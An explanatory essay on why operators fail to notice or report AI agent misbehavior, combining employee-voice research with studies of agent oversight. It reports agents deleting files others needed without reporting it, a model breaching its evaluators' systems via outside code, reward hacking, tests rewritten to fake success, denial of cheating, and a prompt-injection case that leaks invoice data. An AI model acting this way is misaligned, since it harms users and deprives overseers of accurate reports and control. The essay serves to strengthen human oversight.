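# Why frontline operators stay silent about AI agent misbehavior, and how to change it

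## Who watches AI agents, and what counts as staying silent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. Where a chatbot would only answer a question about a refund, an agent can issue the refund, edit the customer's record and send the confirmation. Companies use agents to write and test code, handle customer requests and move data between systems. Operators are the people who run, supervise or review these actions as part of their daily work, and they are often the first to see an agent do something it should not.

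Operators hold very different jobs. A software engineer who supervises a coding agent can watch its commands as they run and can usually stop it. A reviewer of a customer-service agent more often reads a sample of conversations afterwards, when any refunds have already gone out. At AI laboratories and testing bodies, employees read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, read them by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Contracted raters, who score an agent's outputs for its developer, often through an outsourcing firm, tend to be furthest from the people who make decisions. They may have only a comment box for raising a concern, while an engineer can bring one to the next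 team meeting.

### What operators may see

Agent misbehavior is any action that goes against the agent's instructions, its permissions or the evident purpose of the task. The definition applies whatever the cause, because an operator who finds a file missing can rarely tell whether the agent misread the request or knowingly took a shortcut, and has reason to report it either way.

Some misbehavior is destructive, as when an agent deletes or overwrites something that people need. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case from tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. An agent was assigned to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

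An agent can also use access that nobody granted it. AISI once gave a model a hacking exercise that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat. It even ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

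Cheating on a task means reaching the goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that the task was never meant to allow, such as looking up the answer online or writing the expected output straight into a program. AI researchers often call this reward hacking. Agents may also falsely report success, saying that the work is finished when it is not, or that the tests pass when they have rewritten the tests. This is a separate problem, but it often accompanies cheating. Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

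How often agents misbehave depends heavily on the model and the setting. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. These rates may not hold in a particular workplace, but if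 even the lowest did, a company that gives its agents a thousand tasks a day would have about eight cheats a day to catch.

Evidence from ordinary use is rougher. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a public collection of 3,607 incidents that users described on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code and file bug reports. An AI classifier sorted the posts, and one post can fall under several headings. Destructive actions make up 17.2% of the collection, unauthorized access 6.6% and reward hacking 6.0%. The classifier rated about four in five incidents as negligible or minor, and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. They also come only from people who chose to post, so they cannot be used to estimate how many others saw something similar and did not report it.

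Software that scans transcripts catches only part of this, so what people notice still matters. AISI treats its own monitor's counts as a lower bound, and NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its review tool can also miss cases.

### Voice, and what silence is not

When operators pass on what they noticed to someone above them, organizational researchers call it upward voice. *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), a review by the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, describes this as employees choosing to take an idea, a worry, an opinion about the work or news of a problem to someone above them. Silence is withholding such input, so a person with nothing to say is not silent in this sense. Psych Safety's online digest of the review, also titled *Employee Voice and Silence*, calls this point crucial.

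In the deleted cache file example, an engineer who never opened the log is not silent, because they noticed nothing. An engineer who saw the deletion, restored the file from a backup and told no one is silent. A colleague who only grumbled about it to a peer is harder to classify. That person spoke, but to nobody who can change the agent's permissions, and Morrison's 2023 sequel to her review, which Psych Safety also summarizes, excludes talk among peers from the definition of voice. For an operator, then, voice means voluntarily telling someone with the power to act.

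All three engineers look the same to the manager because none of them reports anything, but they need different remedies. A clearer log would help the engineer who missed the deletion but not the one who was afraid to mention it.

Morrison's definition fits some operators imperfectly. It covers informal, discretionary communication, whereas flagging bad behavior is part of the job for a transcript reader or a rater. A rater who ticks the box marked "policy violation" is following instructions. But the rater still has to decide whether to mention a pattern that has no box, or whether to follow up when the first flag gets no response. Keeping quiet in those cases fully counts as silence, even though reporting is nominally a duty.

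Researchers also distinguish two kinds of message. Promotive voice offers ideas for improvement ("we should give the agent a practice copy of the database"). Prohibitive voice raises concern about a practice, an incident or harmful behavior ("the agent deleted live records last night"). Reports of agent misbehavior are nearly all prohibitive, which seems to be the harder kind to deliver. Psych Safety's digests of the two reviews mention findings that prohibitive voice raises the speaker's own anxiety while promotive voice raises pride, and that feeling safe is more closely tied to flagging problems than to making suggestions. Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison (2020) acknowledge in *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* that research had focused mostly on ideas for improvement, although studies of prohibitive voice have become more common. That focus makes the research harder to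 apply to agents.

### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning a superior, without being punished or humiliated. The standard source, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), notes that a close-knit team does not automatically have it, because closeness can make people less willing to disagree. It adds that the term does not mean that any behavior is acceptable or that everyone is cheerful.

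Edmondson studied an American office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. She observed meetings and interviewed team members, then sent a survey to every member of 53 teams, including sales, production and product development teams. 427 people in 51 teams answered. They rated statements about their team, such as whether people hold mistakes against you and whether it is safe to take a risk. They also rated how much the team asked for help, sought feedback, talked about errors and tried things out, which she called learning behavior. Two or three managers outside each team, who received its work, rated it separately.

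Teams that felt safer reported much more learning behavior, with a correlation of 0.80 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). That figure may be inflated, because the same people answered both sets of questions in one survey, and a contented team may rate everything generously. The outside managers' ratings are the better test, and they still had a correlation of 0.60 with safety. Edmondson also measured team efficacy, the members' confidence that the team could do its job. Efficacy had no association with learning behavior once she took psychological safety into account.

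The study has limits that its later fame tends to obscure. It covers one company, and it measured safety and behavior at about the same time, so it cannot show whether feeling safe leads teams to talk about errors or the reverse. Learning behavior is also a broad category, and asking a teammate for help is much easier for an engineer than telling a director that the new agent should come offline. The study does establish that teams within a single firm can differ widely. Edmondson had earlier seen the same thing among hospital nurses. A nurse on one team said you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

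Two beliefs matter when someone decides whether to speak up. One is that speaking up is safe, and the other, called perceived impact, is that it will change something. An operator who trusts the manager completely can still say nothing after seeing the last four reports go unanswered.

### Where a concern can go

Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, apply Edmondson's result to AI at work. They argue that a user who sees a model behave unexpectedly needs explicit protection for slowing the work down to raise a safety concern. They call this implication straightforward, which it may be as a recommendation, but the evidence for it is an analogy from furniture teams to people supervising software. They leave testing how such reporting arrangements perform to future studies of real deployments.

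They also argue that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system, an issue Edmondson's study did not address. An escalation channel is a defined route by which a concern reaches someone with both the duty and the authority to act on it. A shared chat room where engineers post odd agent behavior qualifies only if a named person has to read it and can act on what it contains. Stop authority is an operator's right to pause an agent without first asking permission. That right is of little use if the firm cannot pause the agent. In a survey of 1,200 executives by WRITER, a company that sells AI agents, 35% were not very confident that they could "pull the plug" on an agent that was causing damage.

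Listening, in the practical sense used here, is what the recipient does with the warning, which can include investigating, acting, explaining a decision, or ignoring or dismissing the concern. A manager who nods sympathetically but changes nothing and doesn't say why has done little listening.

Whistleblowing, unlike an ordinary report to a manager, means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a protected route outside the chain of command. That route may be inside the organization, such as a hotline to the legal department, or outside it, such as a regulator. An engineer who tells the team lead that the coding agent has been reading other customers' files is using voice. If the team lead suppresses the report and the engineer takes it to a regulator, that is whistleblowing, and company policies and whistleblower laws begin to matter. Morrison's 2023 review excludes external whistleblowing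 from voice, and researchers of organizational behavior generally treat whistleblowing as a separate subject. In practice, an employee may raise the same concern through both routes, often because the ordinary one failed.

### Whose side the research is on

Scholars of industrial relations, who study unions, bargaining and conflict at work, argue that voice research takes management's side. They say it defines voice as constructive input that helps the organization, concentrates on individuals talking to their bosses, and pays little attention to unions, works councils or any case in which workers and managers want different things. Two of these critics, Adrian Wilkinson and Michael Barry, wrote the 2020 article with Morrison, and the three accept much of the criticism. They write that researchers in Morrison's field largely ignored work from industrial relations and gave much less attention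 to employees who speak up for their own legitimate interests. They also fault industrial relations scholars for studying formal structures while showing little interest in why a given person does or doesn't speak.

In her 2023 review, Morrison partly agrees with the critics. She keeps her definition but accepts that the field has neglected collective and formal mechanisms. She also identifies its neglect of misconduct reporting, which Psych Safety describes as the field's most significant blind spot. The standard questionnaires do not cover fraud or harassment, because researchers had more or less equated helping others with helping the organization. The field therefore offered surprisingly little insight into scandals like those at Enron and Wells Fargo, where people knew about the misconduct and said nothing.

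The objection applies to AI agents. Some reports are welcome, since no company wants its agent deleting customer records, and the voice literature is a reasonable guide to those. Other reports go against the employer's interests. A transcript reader's finding might delay a product launch, or a reviewer might notice that the agent wrongly refuses refunds, which saves the company money. An operator may also have a personal stake, such as a fear that the agent will take over the job, and a manager can cite that as a reason to dismiss an accurate report. Findings about helpful suggestions are weak evidence for how people behave in these cases. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that voice research has largely neglected contractors, among other workers, and that contractors' low status and isolation from other workers probably make it harder for them to speak up.

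### From noticing to action

A warning about an agent only helps if an operator notices the problem, decides to speak and tells someone, that person listens, and the organization acts, preferably where the operator can see it. In the case of the deleted cache file, any of these steps could fail. The agent didn't report the deletion, so someone has to notice that the file is missing. That person may decide a missing file is too minor to mention, or may worry about having approved the cleanup. They may tell a team lead who has no say over the agent's permissions, or one who does but thinks it was a one-off glitch. If the permissions do change but nobody tells the engineer who raised the problem, the engineer will conclude that reporting leads nowhere and be less likely to report the next odd log entry.

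## How operators notice a problem, or miss it

Operators have to recognize an odd action as a problem before they can decide whether to report it. They often don't, even when they are looking for mistakes. People who supervise a machine tend to watch it less closely the more reliable it seems. They also tend to accept its recommendations without looking for evidence of their own, which researchers call automation bias. AI agents make problems harder to notice because they work through many steps quickly and describe the result in fluent, confident prose.

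### Work that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

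Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed problems. But in 23 of those cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. One task called for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, though in five of those they didn't realize what the wrong output meant.

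Programming skill helped somewhat. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The success rate also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how often operators elsewhere would miss a problem.

An agent's account of its own work can mislead too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that browses the web. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held two. In a later round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". The researchers then built a display that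 showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were hardly more accurate overall, and they felt more confident about the errors they missed. Each round had only 12 participants.

Professionals take similar shortcuts knowingly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and found that they treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. The researchers describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. The shortcut is understandable, since reading every line would cancel much of the time saved, but it fails badly when the agent has rewritten the tests.

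### An AI "employee" on the org chart

The label a company gives its AI agent may also affect how carefully people check its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers for a joint project of Boston University and the consulting firm BCG. They then gave the managers 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors (job descriptions for HR managers, budgets for finance managers). Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee on their team, or from Alex, a recent human hire. The documents were the same under all three descriptions. The analysis covers the 813 managers who finished and passed an attention check.

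Across all 813 managers surveyed, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically detectable difference to any main outcome. A difference appeared only among the 23% whose companies already list AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart.

| Managers | Stated author of the drafts | Error-catching score | Accountability managers put on themselves | Accountability managers put on the AI |
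|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | AI tool | 0.48 | 59% | 14% |
| All | AI employee | 0.48 | 57% | 17% |
| All | Human employee | 0.48 | 56% | about 0% |
| AI agents on company's chart | AI tool | 0.44 | 51% | 19% |
| AI agents on company's chart | AI employee | 0.37 | 42% | 27% |
| AI agents on company's chart | Human employee | 0.49 | 57% | about 0% |

The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of planted errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. The rows for the two employees show the average for the AI tool plus the estimated effect of the label. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label cut the score by about 16%. It also lowered the managers' share of accountability by 9 percentage points and raised the share placed on the software, which nobody can discipline, by 8 points.

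The same managers asked for a second reviewer more often, 72% of the time against 50% for the AI tool, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. Such a request is not a warning, because it doesn't identify what is wrong. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, called these requests "passing the buck" in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*.

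BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), reports that people found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that this drop occurred only among those whose companies list agents on their charts. Based on this experiment, a company that doesn't list agents has little reason to expect harm from the label. The subgroup is also small, perhaps 60 people per label, and because their companies chose to list agents, those companies may differ from others in ways that affect the result. Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, industry and company size did not explain the pattern. Their figures come from a preliminary March 2026 draft, which they revised in July.

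### Requests that come too fast to read

Many agents pause before a risky step and ask the operator to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people do push back when they get something worth reading.

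Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People in the field call this decline approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start, which could explain some of it. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files might refuse more often. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

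If that figure holds up in ordinary use, handing approvals to software is probably safer. But when the software blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another route on its own, so an operator may never learn that it tried something dangerous.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests from AI agents. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of going faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

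Reading approval requests carefully doesn't always help, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. In 31, the request showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

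Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people also approve too much when the requests are few and written in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Thirty let the agent phone the airport, and twelve let it read private messages. Some of them surely thought calling the airport was a good idea. An approval rate therefore includes both people who didn't look at the request and people who looked and didn't mind, and the second group may never have considered whether the action was part of the task.

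### One step of a long task

An approval request usually shows only the next step, which can be harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the breach.

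In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps lowered that to 32.5%. A display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence lowered it to 24.2%, though the difference between this display and the log could be due to chance. Both at least doubled the time per decision, from 16 seconds to about 33 to 39. For an engineer who gets hundreds of requests a day, the extra time adds up to hours and would probably lead to more skimming.

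Some agents also hand parts of a job to other agents. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what these sub-agents do. Reviewers who see only a sample of conversations, or raters who see one output at a time, have even less to judge from.

### No standard to compare with

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answer, but operators often don't know it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' idea of a correct result was subjective and shifted while the agent worked. One participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. That is sensible, but it only works if someone has defined what the task includes. When the agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file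 to free up space, the mistake was plain because the testers had set up the scenario. In a company with no written rule about which files the agent may touch, an engineer could reasonably conclude that deleting large files is part of a cleanup agent's job.

Without a written standard, operators tend to treat whatever the agent did last week as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights. Those flights had returned safely, and people at NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Operators may reason the same way about an agent that occasionally edits a file outside its folder without causing harm.

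The evidence that this happens with agents is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants some tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task separated the two, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. In their earlier interviews, one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

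That is a loss of attention, whereas the NASA engineers Vaughan described saw the damage and discussed it, but changed their view of whether it mattered. A one-session experiment can show people looking less carefully, but not a team's standards slipping over months.

### How weak the early signs can be

Small oddities are hard to act on because the ones that lead to harm mostly look like the rest. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, examined 214 workplace incidents from a public database built mainly on news reports. They used a language model to help rate each AI system's behavior on 12 pairs of traits, such as imaginative or practical, and compared the ratings with the traits preferred by workers who knew the tasks. In 179 incidents (83.6%), the system had shown a trait that the workers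 didn't want, and the model classified the incident as one that would not have happened otherwise. The most common mismatch was a basic answer where workers needed a precise one.

A South African legal team used a research tool supposedly trained on the country's precedents, and it invented case law that ended up in an urgent court filing. An invented citation looks like a real one until someone looks it up. Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers based firing decisions mainly on punctuality and penalized drivers for traffic and bad weather. The warning sign was a quick decision with no explanation, which an HR worker could easily mistake for the product working as intended.

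The examples are more useful than the 83.6% figure. Every case in the sample ended in an incident, and nobody counted the far more numerous imprecise answers that caused none, so an operator can't use the study to judge how much to worry about the next imprecise answer. A case counted if it had a mismatch on any of the 12 pairs, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. Many of the systems were also not agents.

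### Between missing a problem and reporting it

Most of the 910 testers who approved Anthropic's dangerous command presumably never noticed it, so a hotline or a promise of protection would not have led them to report it. A useful drill therefore has to measure separately whether operators notice a problem and whether they report it.

Many operators probably see an odd log entry and can't tell whether it's a problem or just how the agent works. That doubt makes speaking up look riskier, since they may turn out to be wrong in front of a manager, and less worthwhile, since there may be nothing to fix. This is an inference, because the agent experiments didn't measure it. Asking a colleague is often the quickest way to find out whether an odd action matters, and Edmondson found that asking for help was more common in teams that felt safe. Where operators are afraid to ask, they will miss some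 problems that a short conversation would have identified.

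## How people decide whether to speak

An operator who has noticed a problem still has to decide whether reporting it is worth the trouble. Voice researchers usually say that people weigh the chance that speaking up will help against the chance that it will hurt them. Psych Safety's *Calculus of Voice* takes its name from a 2007 paper in which the management scholars James Detert and Ethan Burris called this an "affect-laden expectancy-like calculus", meaning that people's feelings influence how they estimate those chances.

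The account can be written as a simple rule. A person speaks up when

p × B > q × C

Here p is the person's estimate of the probability that speaking up will change something, and B is how much they would value that change. Similarly, q is their estimate of the probability that speaking up will bring a penalty, and C is how bad that penalty would be, in the same units as B. Perceived impact corresponds to p, and psychological safety means, roughly, that q is low.

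Suppose an engineer finds that a coding agent has been editing files outside its folder, and considers telling the director who chose the agent. The numbers in this example are invented. The engineer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the director will act, and getting the problem fixed is worth 10 points. The engineer also thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the director will write them off as obstructive, which would be a loss of 30 points. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the engineer keeps quiet, even though a penalty is unlikely. If the director had acted on earlier reports and the probability of action rose to 0.5, the expected benefit would be 5 and the engineer would speak. Halving the probability of being written off to 0.05 would also be enough, because the expected loss would drop to 1.5.

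In the formula, p is zero if the engineer is certain that nobody will act, and then no amount of protection makes a report worthwhile. B counts only what the fix is worth to the engineer. Customers whose files the agent might damage could have far more at stake, but their interests affect B only to the extent that the engineer cares about them.

### Fear and futility

When people explain why they kept quiet, they mostly describe one side or the other of this calculation. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important.

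The most common fear, which 30% mentioned, was being labeled something like "troublemaker" or "complainer". Damage to relationships followed at 27.5%, and 25% felt that speaking up would make no difference. Only 22.5% mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% worried about harming somebody else. Many gave several reasons. A third also mentioned their inexperience or low rank.

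So C is often social. One consultant worried less about promotion than about the question "will I become an outcast in the family?" Milliken and her coauthors speculate that a bad label can reinforce itself. Colleagues stop sharing information with a supposed troublemaker, and the person's work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. If they are right, a policy against retaliation removes only part of C, because a company can forbid a manager to fire someone for reporting an agent but can't easily make teammates keep including that person.

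The sample is small, and people studying for a management degree may worry more than most about their reputations. The interviews also show only that nearly everyone has kept quiet at some point, not that they usually do.

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to an expected-value calculation but think the comparison leaves out emotion. They argue that frightened people recall bad outcomes more easily and so overestimate the danger. In the formula, fear raises q before the person starts weighing the options.

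### Unspoken rules

Some people may stay silent without weighing whether to speak. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs that people take for granted, and rarely test, about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In the first of four studies, they interviewed people at a large high-technology company that had invited them to find out why its employees kept quiet. They found that employees were reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. In the second, they used a survey to check how widely people held the beliefs that had come up in the interviews. In the third and fourth, they built questionnaires for five of these beliefs and found that the answers helped predict silence even after accounting for other known causes.

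The five beliefs work as rules:

- Whoever created a process will take criticism of it personally.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't raise a problem in front of your boss's superiors.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of the group; mention the problem privately first.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

The second rule would stop many early warnings about agents, because an operator who spots an odd log entry rarely has proof of a problem, let alone a fix.

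Detert and Edmondson's interviews give the best reason to think that these rules are more than a realistic estimate of the risk. *Effect of Implicit Voice Theories on Employee Constructive Voice and Defensive Silence* (Şahin, Çankir and Serez Arslan, 2021) recounts them. One employee said, "My manager determines my destiny at this company." But when people who considered speaking up risky were asked whether they had ever suffered for it, most said no. Some still thought it was risky even though they said their managers had responded well. This isn't conclusive, because people can learn about a danger from what happens to a colleague, but it suggests that good experiences with one manager change the belief slowly, if at all.

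Breaking a rule can also feel improper rather than frightening. Detert and Edmondson write that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*). An operator who would never criticize a manager's favorite agent in a team meeting may consider that silence good manners.

*Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes kinds of silence by how strong the fear is and how much time there is to respond. Under intense, sudden fear, a person may freeze. With a little less fear or a little more time, the person applies a belief they already hold ("speaking up here is dangerous") and stays quiet without considering alternatives. People weigh their options only when the fear is mild and they have plenty of time. After enough repetition, silence becomes a habit that continues even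 without fear.

*Calculus of Voice* disputes this, arguing that people can calculate too fast to notice, much as they step over a kerb without consciously working out its height. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice whether people change their estimates when their situation changes. If a team gets a more approachable manager, an operator who estimates q each time should soon start reporting more, but one who follows a rule learned at school or under an earlier boss may not notice the change.

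Researchers disagree about whether workplaces shape these rules. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organizations. They found that people in the same team or organization tend to hold similar rules, and that these shared rules help explain people's motives for silence even after accounting for how open the manager or organization seems. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, studied four organizations, found no such clustering in teams, and concluded that the workplace has minimal effect on the rules. Both found that the rules help explain why people withhold things. Knoll and colleagues' result on clustering is somewhat more persuasive because they covered many more organizations. However, their data could not show how the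 rules develop over time, so teams might share a rule because they learned it together or because a company hires similar people.

The rules may also have different effects. Şahin and colleagues tested two of them in a survey of 494 health workers and teachers in Turkey. The belief that speaking up hurts careers predicted defensive silence, which means withholding something out of fear. The belief that one shouldn't embarrass the boss was linked to constructive voice, which means suggesting improvements to the work. Each participant filled in only one survey, so the results don't establish whether the belief or the behavior came first. Someone who has kept quiet for years may adopt the rule later to justify their silence.

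### Why voice and silence need separate remedies

Voice and silence are only weakly related, although the formula seems to imply that they are opposites, so that anything that increases one reduces the other by the same amount. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) tested this with a meta-analysis of earlier studies and a six-month survey of a panel of employees. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between voice and silence was -0.15, whereas it would be close to -1 if they were true opposites.

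Reporting and withholding can be weakly correlated, even though a person who sees a single problem either reports it or doesn't, because the surveys measure behavior over many problems. An operator who sees twenty unusual actions might report ten and withhold ten, while a colleague who sees two might report one and withhold one. The first operator scores higher on both reporting and withholding. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with the formula as an account of one decision. But a manager who hears a lot from a team can't conclude that the team is withholding nothing.

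Sherf and colleagues also found that voice and silence have different main predictors. Psych Safety's digest of the study, also titled *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, gives the figures from the meta-analysis, which covered 162 papers:

| | Share of explained variance in voice | Share of explained variance in silence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived impact | 67% | 11% |
| Psychological safety | 28% | 85% |

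These percentages are shares of the differences between people that the predictors could explain, and much may remain unexplained. The 67% figure doesn't mean that perceived impact determines 67% of decisions to speak.

Sherf and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory from personality research that people have one system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. Because speaking up is an attempt to bring about change and withholding is a way to avoid harm, speaking up depends more on whether change seems possible, and withholding depends more on whether harm seems likely. The theory is plausible, but other explanations could also account for the pattern, and the survey results would stand even if the theory were wrong.

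A later meta-analysis, *When Is Silence Golden* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern across 168 samples and 63,134 employees. Psychological safety and similar factors accounted for a large part of the explained variance in silence, while factors such as autonomy, the freedom to decide how to do one's work, did so for voice. This support is especially useful because Sherf and colleagues had much less data on silence (about 12,500 respondents) than on voice (more than 50,000). But the two meta-analyses are not fully independent, since they draw on the same research field and probably share many studies. Autonomy is also not quite the same as believing that a report will change something.

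Both also share the weaknesses of the surveys they combine. As in Edmondson's study of furniture teams, employees usually rate both their workplace and their own behavior, which can inflate the link between the two. The results also can't show whether feeling influential leads people to speak up or the reverse. Sherf and colleagues surveyed the same people every month for six months, partly to address this second problem. How much people spoke up or withheld did not predict how influential or safe they felt later, which counts against the reverse explanation but does not rule out a third cause. For example, a new manager who answers every report might make people feel influential and separately give them more occasions to speak. Experiments that change how managers behave are a better test.

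The 28% in the table may understate how much feeling safe matters for reports about agents. These reports mostly flag problems, and Psych Safety links that kind of voice more closely to feeling safe. However, Sherf and colleagues argue that flagging a problem is still an attempt to change something, and the digest reports that their data support this.

Even so, the evidence is good enough to recommend that a company work on both beliefs and not expect improving one to improve the other. To convince employees that reporting makes a difference, it can tell an engineer who reported a deleted file what changed in the agent's permissions, or why nothing did. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* recommends such explanations even when a manager drops an idea. To make reporting safer, managers can watch how they and others react to people who raise sensitive subjects or turn out to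 be wrong, and the company can offer an anonymous way to report. Without that safety, a team whose broken tools get fixed quickly may report those problems freely but say nothing about an agent that a vice president likes.

Reducing silence may also benefit the operators themselves. In the meta-analysis, silence accounted for 92% of the explained variance in burnout and voice for 8%. Withholding concerns may contribute to burnout, or people who are already burned out may stop raising concerns.

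### When several people see the same problem

Often several people can see the same log, and each may expect someone else to report the misbehavior it shows. One employee described the result to Milliken and colleagues: "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up." Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet about an issue, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about it and were also uncomfortable raising it.

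In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann turned this situation into a game called the volunteer's dilemma, which *Let George Do It* describes. Each of n people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, everyone gets a benefit b, but each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything.

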